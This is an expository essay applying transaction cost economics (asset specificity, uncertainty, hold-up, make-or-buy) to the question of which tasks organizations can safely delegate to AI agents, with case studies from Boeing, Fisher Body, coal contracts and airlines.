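# Transaction cost economics and which tasks are safe to hand to AI agents

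## The make-or-buy question and how it applies to AI agents

Transaction cost economics explains which activities a firm carries out itself and which it buys from others. The field began with a question Ronald Coase posed in 1937. From the 1970s on, Oliver Williamson developed the question into a theory with testable predictions, and he won a Nobel prize for this work in 2009. More recently, a few economists and computer scientists have begun to apply the theory to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

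The standard case is a manufacturer that must decide whether to make a component or buy it. Boeing has done both with the fuselage of its 737 airliner. Until 2005 it built the fuselage in its own plant in Wichita, Kansas. It then sold the plant to reduce costs, according to DW's *Boeing to acquire subcontractor Spirit for $4.7 billion*, and bought fuselages from the new owner, Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing accounted for around 70% of Spirit's revenue in 2023. Spirit carried heavy debt and struggled with quality, and Forecast International's *End of an Era* (2025) links these problems to delays and defects in several Boeing programs. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. On December 8, 2025, Boeing (2025) announced that it had bought Spirit, along with about 15,000 workers. The price was $8.3 billion, including some $3.6 billion of Spirit's debt. Dave Calhoun, Boeing's chief executive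 when the companies agreed the deal, said it would align both workforces to the same "priorities, incentives and outcomes".

### Coase's question and Williamson's answer

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Economists of the 1930s usually said that prices do coordinate production. Coase pointed out that this description fails inside a firm, where a workman changes departments because a manager orders him to, even if no price has changed.

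His answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A long-term contract saves some of that effort, but the buyer has to sign it before he knows which of several things he will want the seller to do. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees, for a wage, to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later.

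Coase then had to explain why one giant firm does not produce everything. He argued that managing has costs too, and that as a firm takes on more activities, these costs tend to rise and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organize it.

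A transaction occurs when a good or service crosses "a technologically separable interface", according to a 1981 article by Williamson quoted in AcaWiki's *The economics of organization*. In other words, a good, a service or a piece of work passes from one separable stage of activity to the next. The arrival of a fuselage at final assembly is a transaction whether or not Boeing owns the plant it came from. A transaction cost is the cost of arranging, checking, adjusting and enforcing such an exchange, as distinct from the cost of doing the work. Inspecting the fuselage on arrival and renegotiating the delivery schedule are therefore transaction costs, while riveting it is a production cost.

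The idea had a poor reputation for decades because economists could invoke some transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact (Tadelis and Williamson 2012, *Transaction Cost Economics*). Williamson's remedy was to identify what makes a transaction costly and how forms of organization differ, then predict which form would go with which kind of transaction.

He started from two assumptions about people. Bounded rationality means that people try to act rationally but have limited knowledge and foresight, so that no complex contract covers everything that may happen. Opportunism is self-interest pursued by deceit or by exploiting a partner's weak position. Williamson, in *Transaction cost economics*, an overview for students, describes its usual commercial form: a partner abandons the spirit of cooperation and holds to the letter of the contract. He does not suppose that everyone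 behaves this way. Most people do what they say most of the time, in his account, and the danger grows with the stakes. (Whether an AI agent can be opportunistic is disputed. The company that supplies it plainly can.)

Governance is the arrangement under which the parties carry out a transaction. Under market governance, two independent firms trade at an agreed price, each keeps what it earns, any change requires renegotiation, and courts settle disputes. Under hierarchy, one owner or manager can direct both sides and settle their disputes. Under hybrid governance, which lies between the two, the firms stay separate but bind themselves with long-term contracts and safeguards. A firm's divisions have weaker financial incentives than independent suppliers do. Tadelis and Williamson regard this as a deliberate feature of hierarchy, because a division that kept its own profits would have reason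 to resist instructions that cost it money.

The theory's central claim is that transactions go to the form of governance that handles them at the lowest cost. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, calls this the efficient alignment hypothesis. Standard screws belong on the market because many suppliers can deliver them, and buyers and sellers need only the new price to adjust when conditions change. With an aircraft section, however, buyer and supplier have to revise their plans together when a design changes or a delivery slips. Tadelis and Williamson illustrate this with another Boeing airliner, the 787. In late 2007 its outside suppliers were struggling with their own problems and neglected the needs of the aircraft as a whole. Serious delays followed, and Boeing relieved the problem in 2009 by buying the fuselage supplier.

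Williamson argues that a firm cannot buy its supplier, leave it to run as before, and step in only when coordination would help, because nobody can enforce the promises this would require. If the firm could do this, a large firm would always do at least as well as separate firms. But the new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, so the supplier's managers lose their reason to economize. They may also take less care of equipment they no longer own, and the owner discovers the neglect late. Hierarchy therefore has its own costs, and it is worthwhile only where the gain from coordination exceeds them. Economists also express this comparison as a formal model.

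Four features of a transaction predict whether a firm will do the work in-house, which economists call hierarchy, or buy it from an outside supplier. Asset specificity is how much value an investment loses when its owner moves it to another use or partner, and the more specific the investment, the stronger the case for hierarchy. Uncertainty is how likely circumstances are to depart from what the parties agreed, and it favors hierarchy when the parties also depend on each other. Frequency is how often the transaction recurs. Repetition makes it easier to recover the cost of a specialized in-house arrangement, but it also gives an outside supplier a reason to protect its reputation. Measurement difficulty is how hard it is to tell good work from bad, and when it is high, a contract for results is hard to enforce.

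Measurement difficulty is missing from Williamson's 1981 list, which has only the other three. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), a paper on business software, counts the difficulty of monitoring as part of uncertainty. For AI agents, it makes sense to treat the two separately. It may be very uncertain whether an agent will find a proof of a given theorem, yet a computer can easily check a formal proof once the agent has produced one.

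### Three questions about AI agents

Applied to AI, "make or buy" can refer to three different decisions or effects, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether an agent or a person does a given task. A retailer that uses an agent to handle customer refunds has chosen the agent, regardless of who built it. The retailer is the deployer, meaning the organization that puts the agent to work. It also has to choose how closely to watch the agent. Under delegation with outcome check, the agent works alone and someone examines only the result. Under supervised delegation, a person can watch the work, approve steps and intervene. Under direct human control, a person does the work or makes each consequential decision.

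Another question is whether the deployer builds the agent or rents it from a supplier. This is the original make-or-buy question, between two companies, and *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* addresses it. If one bank gives its bookkeeping to an agent it built and another gives the same work to a rented agent, both have made the same decision about who does the task, but the source of the agent still affects the risk. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis warns that a deployer that relies on an outside model faces unannounced changes in its behavior, price, availability and handling of data (Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*).

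AI agents may shrink firms by making markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coasean Singularity* that transaction costs consist largely of the human labor of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. If agents can do this work at very low cost, firms may buy more of what they now make. The paper also describes how agents can make markets harder to use by causing congestion. For example, applying for jobs takes so little effort that employers have been flooded with candidates.

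Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider the costs inside the firm. Human managers can absorb and pass on only so much information, which limits how large a firm they can run. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and if they lower the cost of coordination, firms could spread into many industries. They cite a model in which falling organizational costs abruptly shift an economy from many specialized firms to a few very large ones.

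Coase remarked in a footnote that the telephone would make firms smaller if it lowered the cost of using the market by more than it lowered the cost of organizing within the firm, and larger in the opposite case. Nobody yet has the data to say which effect agents will have. Knowing this would help little in deciding which tasks are safe to hand over. Safety depends on who does the task, and the choice between building and renting an agent matters where it changes how much control the deployer has over the agent.

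### Contractor or subordinate

Few studies apply the theory to individual tasks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, states that no earlier study had used transaction cost economics to ask how companies should govern AI code generators. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) devote a paragraph to the subject in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They expect routine tasks to involve little negotiation or delay because such tasks are easier to monitor. They suggest that high-consequence tasks in critical fields may require monitoring so expensive that a person becomes the cheaper choice. They offer this as reasoning, without measurements.

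Before we can use the theory to make predictions about particular tasks, we have to decide what an AI agent corresponds to in it. Coase drew on the English law of master and servant to distinguish servants from independent contractors. A master may tell a servant what work to do, and when and how to do it, whereas an independent contractor owes only the result and manages the work himself.

Suppose an agent is like an outside contractor. The deployer states what it wants, the agent works by its own methods, and the deployer judges the result. Standard, predictable and easily checked work then goes to the agent, and the deployer checks the outcome, much as a firm buys screws on the market. People should keep work that draws on knowledge peculiar to the organization, that instructions cannot cover in advance, or whose quality is hard to judge. Tasks in between go to the agent under supervision,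 which corresponds to the hybrid arrangement between buying on the market and making in-house.

Suppose instead that an agent is like a subordinate under full direction. The deployer can change its instructions halfway through a task without renegotiating, stop it at any time, and record every step it takes. Such powers make hierarchy suitable for specific, uncertain and hard-to-measure work. If agents are comparable to subordinates in this way, the theory would give no general reason to reserve that work for people.

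There is some case for treating an AI agent as a subordinate, since it draws no profit from its work and has no rival employer. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers could in principle give agents goals that leave no motive to shirk, which would make much monitoring unnecessary. But they also raise the main objection, which is that designers cannot be sure what a finished system is pursuing. Designers train many AI systems by rewarding the behavior they want, and they cannot specify that reward for every situation, just as the parties to a contract cannot write a clause for every event. A deployer with an unlimited right to give orders may therefore still not know how the agent will respond to them.

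Spinellis finds that delegating to an agent resembles both ordinary management and outsourcing. In all three, someone has to specify the result, grant only the necessary authority, monitor progress, check the output and remain accountable. He also lists ways agents differ from both employees and conventional suppliers. Employees build up knowledge of the organization over years, and conscientious ones hesitate over an instruction that is formally correct but plainly absurd. Agents usually have no reliable memory of earlier work and often don't hesitate over such instructions. Managers have much more practice spotting evasion and inexperience in people than spotting fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. An agent can also repeat a small misunderstanding thousands of times before anyone notices.

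His example of failed delegation inside a firm is Barings Bank, and it counts against treating an AI agent as a subordinate simply because the deployer has authority over it. Nick Leeson was an employee, so his managers had the authority to intervene, but nobody was in a position to use it. He effectively controlled both the trading and the back office that processed it, the reporting lines were ambiguous, and he concealed his losses until they brought down the 230-year-old bank in 1995. The official inquiry found that management had not understood the activity it had delegated. An agent therefore counts as a subordinate in the theory's sense only if someone at the deployer can follow its work and correct it in time.

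In a 1987 lecture, Coase called his reliance on the employment relation the main weakness of his 1937 article, because it gave an incomplete picture of the firm and misdirected attention. Tadelis and Williamson, who report this, add that a general theory of firms and markets came from the make-or-buy decision rather than from employment. The theory's core predictions are therefore about stages of production under common or separate ownership. Applying them to a manager and an assistant, human or artificial, requires a further argument.

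A rented agent may fit neither description well. Tadelis and Williamson mention a less common arrangement, the cost-plus contract, in which the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and the supplier, within limits, does what the buyer asks. Both the supplier's incentive to keep costs down and the buyer's administrative control are weak. A deployer that pays for each unit of computation seems to be in a similar position. The agent complies readily, but the supplier earns more when a task takes longer, and the deployer has no authority over how the supplier trains the model.

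Spinellis ends with advice close to what the contractor mapping predicts. He would hand over tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks. He would keep final responsibility for safety-critical decisions, employment and legal judgments, irreversible financial transactions, and important work that nobody in the organization can assess. He argues from well-known cases and management practice, so his agreement with the mapping is not an independent test of it. Later sections test which mapping holds for which tasks, first one predictor at a time and then against what organizations have delegated.

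### Three meanings of "safe"

Reversibility is part of Spinellis's advice, and Tomašev and colleagues list it as a characteristic of tasks, along with criticality, which is how severe the consequences are if the task goes wrong. The four predictors include neither reversibility nor criticality, partly because "safe to delegate" can mean at least three things.

A task can be safe in the sense that the deployer can give clear instructions, check the work and correct it at little expense. Transaction cost economics deals directly with these costs of governing a task.

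A task can also be safe in the sense that it is unlikely to harm the deployer. Low governance costs do not guarantee this. An instruction to delete a database is short and its result is easy to verify, but if the agent deletes the wrong one, the loss may be permanent. The theory can account for that risk to the extent that the deployer foresees it and counts it as a cost. The task may also harm the deployer's standing, which a comparison of contracting costs can easily miss. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that an organization may have to defend an agent's output as its own action, even when another company holds the records needed for that defense.

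Finally, a task can be safe in that it is unlikely to harm others. An applicant who has an agent send out five hundred job applications runs little risk and can check the work quickly, but employers have to sort through the applications, which is the burden Shahidi and colleagues describe. Outsiders can suffer much graver harms in the same way. The passengers on the 737 MAX that lost a panel in 2024 had no part in the contract between Boeing and Spirit, and the danger to them would count in a comparison of the two companies' costs only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers made the companies pay for it.

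## Asset specificity: knowledge and equipment that fit only one relationship

Much of the research in transaction cost economics concerns asset specificity, or how far an investment is tied to one use or partner. A specific investment changes both sides' bargaining positions after the contract has begun. When an AI agent does the work, the asset is usually knowledge rather than equipment. Unlike a machine, knowledge can be written down and copied.

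### How a specific investment changes the bargaining

Suppose a carmaker wants a new door panel. Many workshops can bid, and competition keeps the price close to cost. The winner then buys a stamping tool shaped for this one panel. Now neither side can easily replace the other, because no other carmaker needs the tool and this carmaker would have to wait for another workshop to build a second one. Tadelis and Williamson call this change from many bidders to few the Fundamental Transformation.

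Suppose the tool costs the workshop 80. It is worth 100 when used to make panels for this carmaker and 30 in its best alternative use. The difference of 70 is the quasi-rent, the value the tool would lose if the workshop and the carmaker stopped working together. Before buying the tool, the workshop would have refused any deal that paid it less than 80. After buying it, the workshop is better off accepting any payment above 30 than walking away.

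The carmaker can therefore reopen the price. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's dependence to demand better terms after the other has invested. If the two split the 70 evenly, the workshop gets 30 plus 35, or 65, and loses 15 on the tool. The workshop can also hold up the carmaker if the carmaker needs the panels at once and has no other source. The workshop can then demand up to 100, whatever price they agreed.

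A workshop that expects to receive 65 will not spend 80 on the tool, so the gain of 20 that the tool would have produced never comes about. Joskow (2003), in *Vertical Integration*, a survey of the field, sets out a simple model of this loss. A buyer wants one unit of a product that is worth v to it. The supplier first invests an amount I, which lowers its production cost C(I). The two have agreed no price in advance, and after the investment they split the gain from trade equally. The price is then:

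P = [C(I) + v] / 2

The supplier's profit is v/2 − C(I)/2 − I. Each dollar the investment cuts from production cost therefore adds only fifty cents to the supplier's profit, and the buyer gets the rest. The supplier stops investing when another dollar would save less than two dollars of production cost, even though the two firms together would gain from any extra dollar of investment that saved more than one dollar.

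If the parties fix the price before the supplier invests, the supplier keeps the whole saving and invests the right amount. Joskow explains that this often fails in practice because the supplier may refuse to deliver unless the buyer pays more, and going to court is slow, costly and uncertain. Contracts also can't cover every event. The property-rights theory of Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart assumes that the parties bargain efficiently once they have invested, so the only loss comes from investing the wrong amount. Williamson puts more weight on the haggling itself and on the failure to adjust the work when conditions change. Common ownership reduces both problems because one owner gains little by moving money between its own divisions.

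Economists distinguish several kinds of specificity:

| Kind | What ties the asset to one partner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The design of equipment | A power-station boiler built to burn one type of coal |
| Human | Skills that people gain by working on one product or with one partner | Engineers who have learned to design a particular aircraft component |
| Site | A location that is expensive to change | A power station beside a coal mine |
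| Dedicated | Capacity that only one customer's orders justify | A remote mineral deposit that a mining company develops for one large user |
| Brand | A reputation attached to one name | The McDonald's name, on which its franchisees depend |
| Temporal | The need for delivery at a particular moment | A ship section without which work at the yard stops |

Tadelis and Williamson note that specificity can also arise without anyone investing in it, as when two parties pick up knowledge and skills while working together. They add that a buyer can reduce specificity by redesigning the product with fewer special features, though this usually reduces performance somewhat.

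### Car components and coal contracts

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, tested the theory on components of American cars. They used a probit model, a regression that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and found that General Motors and Ford were more likely to make a component themselves if its design required more engineering effort. The companies were also more likely to make components that only one carmaker used and whose design had to fit closely with other parts of the car.

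Their explanation rests on human specificity. A supplier that develops a new component gains know-how at the carmaker's expense, and the carmaker cannot hand that know-how to a rival supplier "like a book of blueprints", as their conclusion puts it (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022). The first supplier therefore has an advantage in every later negotiation, which the carmaker avoids by developing the component itself.

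Engineering effort is an imperfect measure of specificity. A component that takes a long time to design is probably also complex and hard to describe in a contract, so some of the effect may come from uncertainty. Monteverde and Teece also acknowledged that Japanese carmakers were less integrated and seemed to cooperate closely with their suppliers without owning them. Common ownership can therefore solve the problem that specific know-how creates, but other arrangements may solve it too.

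Coal contracts provide evidence on one such arrangement, the long-term contract. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts that coal suppliers and American electric utilities negotiated before 1979. He compared the contract length agreed at signing with the importance of specific investments. Contracts were longer for power stations at the mouth of a mine and for utilities that bought from regions with little spot trading, where a buyer could not easily switch sellers.

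Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) later studied coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, and their results mostly agreed. Contracts were longer where utilities had built generating units for a specific coal and where mines had made specific investments in reserves. But mines with more dedicated capacity had shorter contracts, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Contracts also became shorter as a buyer and seller gained experience with each other, possibly because experience built trust and made a long formal commitment less necessary.

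In these studies, the contract might explain the investment rather than the reverse, since a utility may build beside a mine because it already expects a long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by using the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which changed how American utilities bought coal. Joskow had pointed out in his survey that environmental rules made it attractive for power stations to be able to burn several kinds of coal. This left them less dependent on any one supplier, so he expected shorter contracts. Kacker compared the change in contracts among utilities affected by the law with the change among others. Where specificity fell, utilities moved to shorter contracts with fixed prices. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier comparisons, although it concerns the terms of contracts rather than ownership.

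Studies of many other industries support the same conclusion. Lafontaine and Slade (2007) find in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* that the accumulated evidence is often strong enough to outweigh doubts about individual studies.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

The best-known example of hold-up comes from the early car industry. In 1919 Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to supply General Motors. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, describes the contract that protected the investment. General Motors promised to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, so it could not threaten to take its orders elsewhere. This left Fisher free to raise its prices, so the contract also set the price at cost plus a margin that the parties intended as a normal return on Fisher's capital.

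In 1922 General Motors asked Fisher to build smaller body plants right next to its assembly plants, which the contract did not cover. In the version of the story that Benjamin Klein and two colleagues made famous in 1978, Fisher refused, and General Motors eventually bought the company to end the dispute. General Motors already owned 60% of the shares, but Fisher had a veto over the trust that held them. General Motors acquired the remaining 40% in 1926.

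Ronald Coase challenged this account in 2000. Every plant Fisher built between 1922 and 1924 stood next to a General Motors assembly plant. Coase also argued that companies seldom exploit a partner this way because they need its future business, and that contracts can deal with much of the remaining risk.

Klein accepts the facts about the plants but maintains that a hold-up took place. In his account, Fisher used its reluctance as a bargaining tool and agreed to build only after General Motors offered to pay for half of the new investment. The price formula stayed the same, so Fisher earned a margin designed for a company that paid for all its own plants, though it paid for only part of them. General Motors could not switch suppliers because it had promised to buy only from Fisher, and so the clause meant to protect Fisher against hold-up left General Motors exposed.

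Under this defense, the hold-up still happened but did less harm to efficiency, because it transferred money from General Motors to Fisher without putting the plants in the wrong places. Klein's evidence of real waste comes from 1925 and 1926, when the two companies could not agree on a new plant for Buick bodies in Flint, Michigan, and Fisher kept supplying them from Detroit. He attributes the deadlock to the simultaneous negotiations over Fisher's remaining shares. General Motors did not want to pay a price that reflected the extra profits from the 1922 deal. The merger negotiations therefore contributed to the waste, which ended once the companies merged.

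Langlois and Robertson, in *Explaining Vertical Integration*, conclude that no single theory always fits the history of the early American car industry. They think "dynamic" versions of transaction cost theory explain it better than asset specificity does, and that a full account has to include demand, economies of scale and the industry's age.

The tools and dies for the car bodies were useless to any other carmaker, but according to Klein's article, General Motors bought and owned them, so they were not the investment that Fisher had to protect. This bears on AI agents because it shows that an asset can fit only one organization without making that organization's supplier vulnerable, provided the organization owns the asset.

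Klein also objects to Williamson's definition of opportunism, which involves guile. In Klein's view, a hold-up needs no deceit. One can occur whenever an event falls outside the contract and one side's concern for its reputation is too weak to stop it from taking advantage.

### Knowledge of the organization

In most office work, the specific asset is knowledge of the organization. An experienced bookkeeper knows which customer pays late but always pays, which manager has to approve an unusual expense, and why the company stopped using a certain supplier. Some of this is in the accounts or in a manual, but she learned the rest by doing the job.

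Suppose a bookkeeper's skills are worth 100 a year to her company and 30 to any other. The 30 is general bookkeeping, which a capable AI agent can already do. The other 70 comes from knowing this company, and it gives her some bargaining power because the company would lose it if she left. If the company can write down enough of her knowledge to capture 50 of the 70, an agent with these notes can do work worth 80. The remaining 20 stays in people's heads. Replacing her with the agent makes sense only if the company saves more than the missing 20 plus the cost of writing the notes and keeping them current.

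Once the notes exist, the company can copy them at almost no cost. A new bookkeeper might need months to learn the job, whereas a thousand copies of an agent can use the same file on the same day. The company also owns the notes, just as General Motors owned the dies. They are nearly worthless to other companies, but if they are in plain language, another supplier's agent can read them too. In that case the notes create little quasi-rent for the current supplier to exploit. (Instructions tuned to one model, or a memory that the supplier stores, would create more.)

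The Fundamental Transformation may therefore be weaker with agents than with people. A person who does a job for a year becomes harder to replace, even if nobody planned it. An agent without lasting memory gains no such advantage, however many tasks it completes. If it does keep a memory of earlier work, the advantage goes to whoever controls that memory.

The deployer may also create a different dependence. If it lets its experienced staff go once the agent is working, nobody is left who can supply the missing 20 or take the work back. After a year or two, it may no longer be able to choose between people and agents, because it has only agents and aging notes.

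Writing the knowledge down is also hard because the people who have it may not want to share it, since it helps protect their jobs. Joskow makes a similar point about firms in general, where employees may hold back information that could hurt their chances of promotion or of keeping their position. The bookkeeper in the example above would do the work of writing the notes and then lose most of her bargaining power. She has even less reason to invest in them than the supplier in Joskow's model, which keeps half the gain.

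Some knowledge is very hard to write down. Monteverde and Teece's remark about blueprints applies here too. An agent can take over the blueprint at once, but an experienced engineer may never have put into words the sense that a design is going wrong. The bookkeeper may not realize that she treats two customers differently until someone asks her why.

### The cost of passing context on

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, proposes a name for part of this expense. Contextual transaction cost is the cost of making the context of a task usable as it passes between AI agents, memory systems, tools and human reviewers. For each event in a piece of work, such as one agent passing a summary to another, Liu writes:

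CTC = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

Here τ is the amount of text to process and the resulting delay, H is a handoff between agents, C is the information lost when context is shortened, D is semantic drift (a change in meaning), V is the burden of verification, and G is the cost of governance. The weights w₁ to w₆ express how much each item matters. The cost of the whole task is the sum over all events. In this framework, dividing work among several agents is worthwhile when the gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and verification exceed the added costs of context, computing and risk.

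Liu was writing about agent collectives, but the same problems arise when a person briefs an agent. Suppose the bookkeeper writes that payments to a certain supplier "usually wait for the site manager" but leaves out the reason, which is a loss through compression. An agent then summarizes the note for another agent as "always wait", which is drift. When an urgent and legitimate invoice arrives, the second agent holds it, and somebody has to find out why.

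The formula is a proposal, and Liu has not estimated its weights from work in real organizations. The experiments, which Liu describes as preparation for field studies, consist of 8,000 simulated tasks and 80 small runs with real language models. In the runs with commercial models, a single agent scored 92.0 for quality, with an average context cost of 0.93 on Liu's index. Four handoffs through a shared memory raised quality slightly, to 94.1, and context cost to 9.79. A fixed sequence of planning, solving, reviewing and combining had lower quality and a higher context cost than the single agent.

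Each of these averages comes from only twelve runs, with small models released in 2025. Liu also reports that efficiency fell by about half when agents used the shared memory, but the efficiency measure divides by a total that includes the context cost, so a higher context cost automatically lowers it. The quality scores are more informative, and they suggest that extra handoffs do not reliably improve work that one agent can already do well.

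The tasks imitated public tests of software repair, answering questions about documents, legal review and literature synthesis. None depended on knowing how a particular organization works, so the results do not measure how much an agent's success depends on such knowledge. A direct test would give an agent the same set of tasks from one organization twice, first with only general instructions and then with the organization's notes. A third round, with an experienced employee available to answer questions, would show how much the notes had left out.

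Liu's account of shared memory points to a danger in easy copying. If a shared memory stores an error, every agent that relies on it may treat the error as fact until someone notices. A bookkeeper who misremembers a rule affects her own work, and a colleague may correct her. Outdated rules cause the same problem as errors, because they look no different in the file from current ones.

An organization can avoid some of these costs by making its work less specific. If a company has twelve invoice formats because twelve customers once asked for them, it can persuade the customers to accept one instead of explaining all twelve to an agent. As Tadelis and Williamson's point about product design implies, the company may lose something by standardizing, since some customers had good reasons for their requests.

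### What each mapping predicts

Under the contractor mapping, agents get tasks that need mostly general skill, such as translating a standard text or fixing a common kind of software error, and people keep tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of the organization. As organizations write more of that knowledge down, they should delegate more tasks to agents.

This prediction rests on the risk that an agent won't know what it needs to know, whereas firms usually keep specific work in-house largely because an outside supplier could hold them up for better terms. An agent that owns nothing and keeps no profit has no obvious reason to do that, though its supplier might. Ownership and long contracts reduce hold-up, but they don't put the bookkeeper's knowledge into the agent's instructions.

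Under the subordinate mapping, the deployer can still give the agent specific work, but should provide more context and supervise it more closely. Supervision helps partly because it lets people pass on knowledge they never wrote down. Even if the bookkeeper can't list every exception in advance, she can stop a payment when she sees that it is wrong.

Both mappings predict that people will not delegate work that depends on unwritten knowledge when nobody who has that knowledge can watch the agent. Their predictions differ for highly specific work that is well documented and supervised by an experienced person. The contractor mapping predicts that organizations will delegate less of this work than of general work, while the subordinate mapping predicts that they will delegate just as much and supervise it more.

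## Uncertainty: instructions that cannot cover every case

A specific investment is dangerous only if the contract leaves something open. The workshop in the door-panel example bought a stamping tool for 80 that would be worth 30 to anyone else. Suppose the carmaker signs a contract that commits it to pay 90 for the tool's work and fixes what each side must do if steel doubles in price, the panel changes shape or customers stop buying the car. If a court would enforce every clause immediately, the carmaker could not reopen the price, and the workshop could safely buy the tool despite depending on one customer.

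Real contracts have gaps because some events are impossible to foresee and others are too unlikely to be worth a clause. Tadelis and Williamson explain that a gap causes trouble only when an event the contract doesn't cover occurs, the stakes are high enough for one side to insist on the letter of the contract, and the courts are too slow or know too little to settle the matter well. Contracts have more gaps when a product has many features that may need changing and when many kinds of events can affect those features, so researchers often use a product's complexity as a measure of uncertainty.

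Scott Masten (1984), in *The Organization of Production*, examined which components an aerospace contractor made itself and which it bought. He distinguished complex components from simple ones, and components that suited only this buyer from those that others could use. He then estimated the probability of in-house production for each combination:

| | Design suits only this buyer | Others can use the design |
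|---|---|---|
| Complex component | 92% | 2% |
| Simple component | 31% | under 1% |

Complexity made almost no difference when other buyers could use the component, because the contractor could replace a supplier who caused problems. It tripled the probability of in-house production when the design suited only one buyer. The 31% probability for simple components of this kind suggests that even their contracts left some gaps. Masten's figures come from a single contractor, but they illustrate why the theory treats uncertainty as a reason for hierarchy only when the parties also depend on each other.

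### Adapting alone and adapting together

When circumstances change, someone has to adapt the work. Tadelis and Williamson distinguish two ways to do this, which they trace to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the management writer Chester Barnard.

In Hayek's kind of adaptation, each party adjusts by itself. Gasoline prices rose sharply in 2008, and carmakers responded by investing in vehicles that used other fuels. They did not need to consult the oil companies or know why the price had risen. Markets do this well because each firm can learn most of what it needs to know from the price.

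Barnard was interested in changes that work only if several parties make them together. If an engineer moves a joint between two sections of an aircraft, both sections have to change, and a supplier that adjusts only its own section makes matters worse. Prices do little to coordinate such changes. If one firm makes both sections, a manager can order both changes, while independent firms have to agree on who does what and who pays.

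Tadelis and Williamson illustrate this problem with the delays to Boeing's 787. In their account, Boeing outsourced the airliner on an unprecedented scale and gave up the advantages of continuous coordination. The delays eased after Boeing bought the fuselage supplier. The case fits the theory well, but it is a single example, and a company that outsources so much at once can run into trouble for many reasons.

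Airlines provide better evidence because they make the same decision on many routes. Large American airlines sell tickets for short connecting flights that regional airlines operate under the large airlines' brands. A few regionals belong to the large airlines, but most are independent companies with lower labor costs.

A large airline plans its schedule months ahead. In bad weather, the aviation authority limits how many aircraft may land at an airport. *What Does Governance Do?* (Forbes, Gil and Zanarone, 2025) reports that this happens on almost three quarters of winter days at the most congested airports. The airline then wants to delay or cancel some flights and use their landing slots for its most valuable ones. It can do this freely with flights that it or its subsidiary operates, but an independent regional airline has to agree, under severe time pressure, to a change that disrupts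 its own crews and mainly benefits the large airline. The contract between them cannot settle these exchanges in advance because nobody can predict the restrictions.

In *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, Forbes and Lederman (2009) tested whether large airlines use regional carriers they own where schedule changes matter most. They looked at routes with bad weather, where the schedule changes often, and routes closely tied into the airline's network, where a poor decision does more harm. They found a robust relationship between ownership and these conditions. In a 2010 study, they found that an airline's own flights had shorter delays at airports where it operated more of its flights itself.

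Authority over landing slots accounts for only part of the benefit. Forbes and colleagues compared an airline's own flights with its outsourced flights on the same route, where it had equal control over the slots for both. Flights operated by the airline's own staff were still delayed about seven minutes less, and the difference was larger on days with bad weather. They attribute this to how the operating company manages its pilots and ground crews. But outsourced flights did about as well when the two companies had a valuable long-term relationship. A partner that expects years of profitable business has a reason to cooperate on matters the contract leaves out, so ownership is not the only way to deal with an incomplete contract.

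### Fixed prices and the cost of a change

Contracts also differ in how well they cope with changes, as in construction. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum and the builder keeps whatever he saves. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model a buyer who chooses both the form of contract and how much of the design to complete before work starts.

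Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a simplified version. Let τ be the probability that the plans cover whatever happens on site. The buyer's gain, leaving out the number of bidders, is:

U = τv + (1 − τ)v(y) − c(y) − d(τ, T)

Here v is the value of the building if the plans work, and v(y) is its lower value if the parties have to change them. The building costs c(y), and the design costs d(τ, T), where T is the complexity of the project. The contract is fixed-price if y = 0 and cost-plus if y = 1. A fixed price gives the builder a stronger reason to cut costs, so c(0) is lower than c(1). But changing the plans under a fixed price requires a new negotiation, which wastes time and money, so v(0) is lower than v(1).

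Suppose the building is worth 100 if the plans work. If they don't, it is worth 80 under a fixed price and 95 under cost-plus. Construction costs 70 under a fixed price and 76 under cost-plus, so the fixed price is better by 6 if the plans work. If they don't, the building loses 20 in value under a fixed price and 5 under cost-plus, a difference of 15. Cost-plus is therefore better when the probability that the plans fail exceeds 6/15, or 40%.

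Complexity raises that probability. A warehouse is cheap to design completely, but each further bit of certainty about a hospital costs more, so the hospital's buyer stops at a less complete design. The choice of contract also affects the design, because buyers who choose cost-plus have less reason to plan every detail. In the example, raising τ by one percentage point is worth 0.20 under a fixed price but only 0.05 under cost-plus, where changes do less damage.

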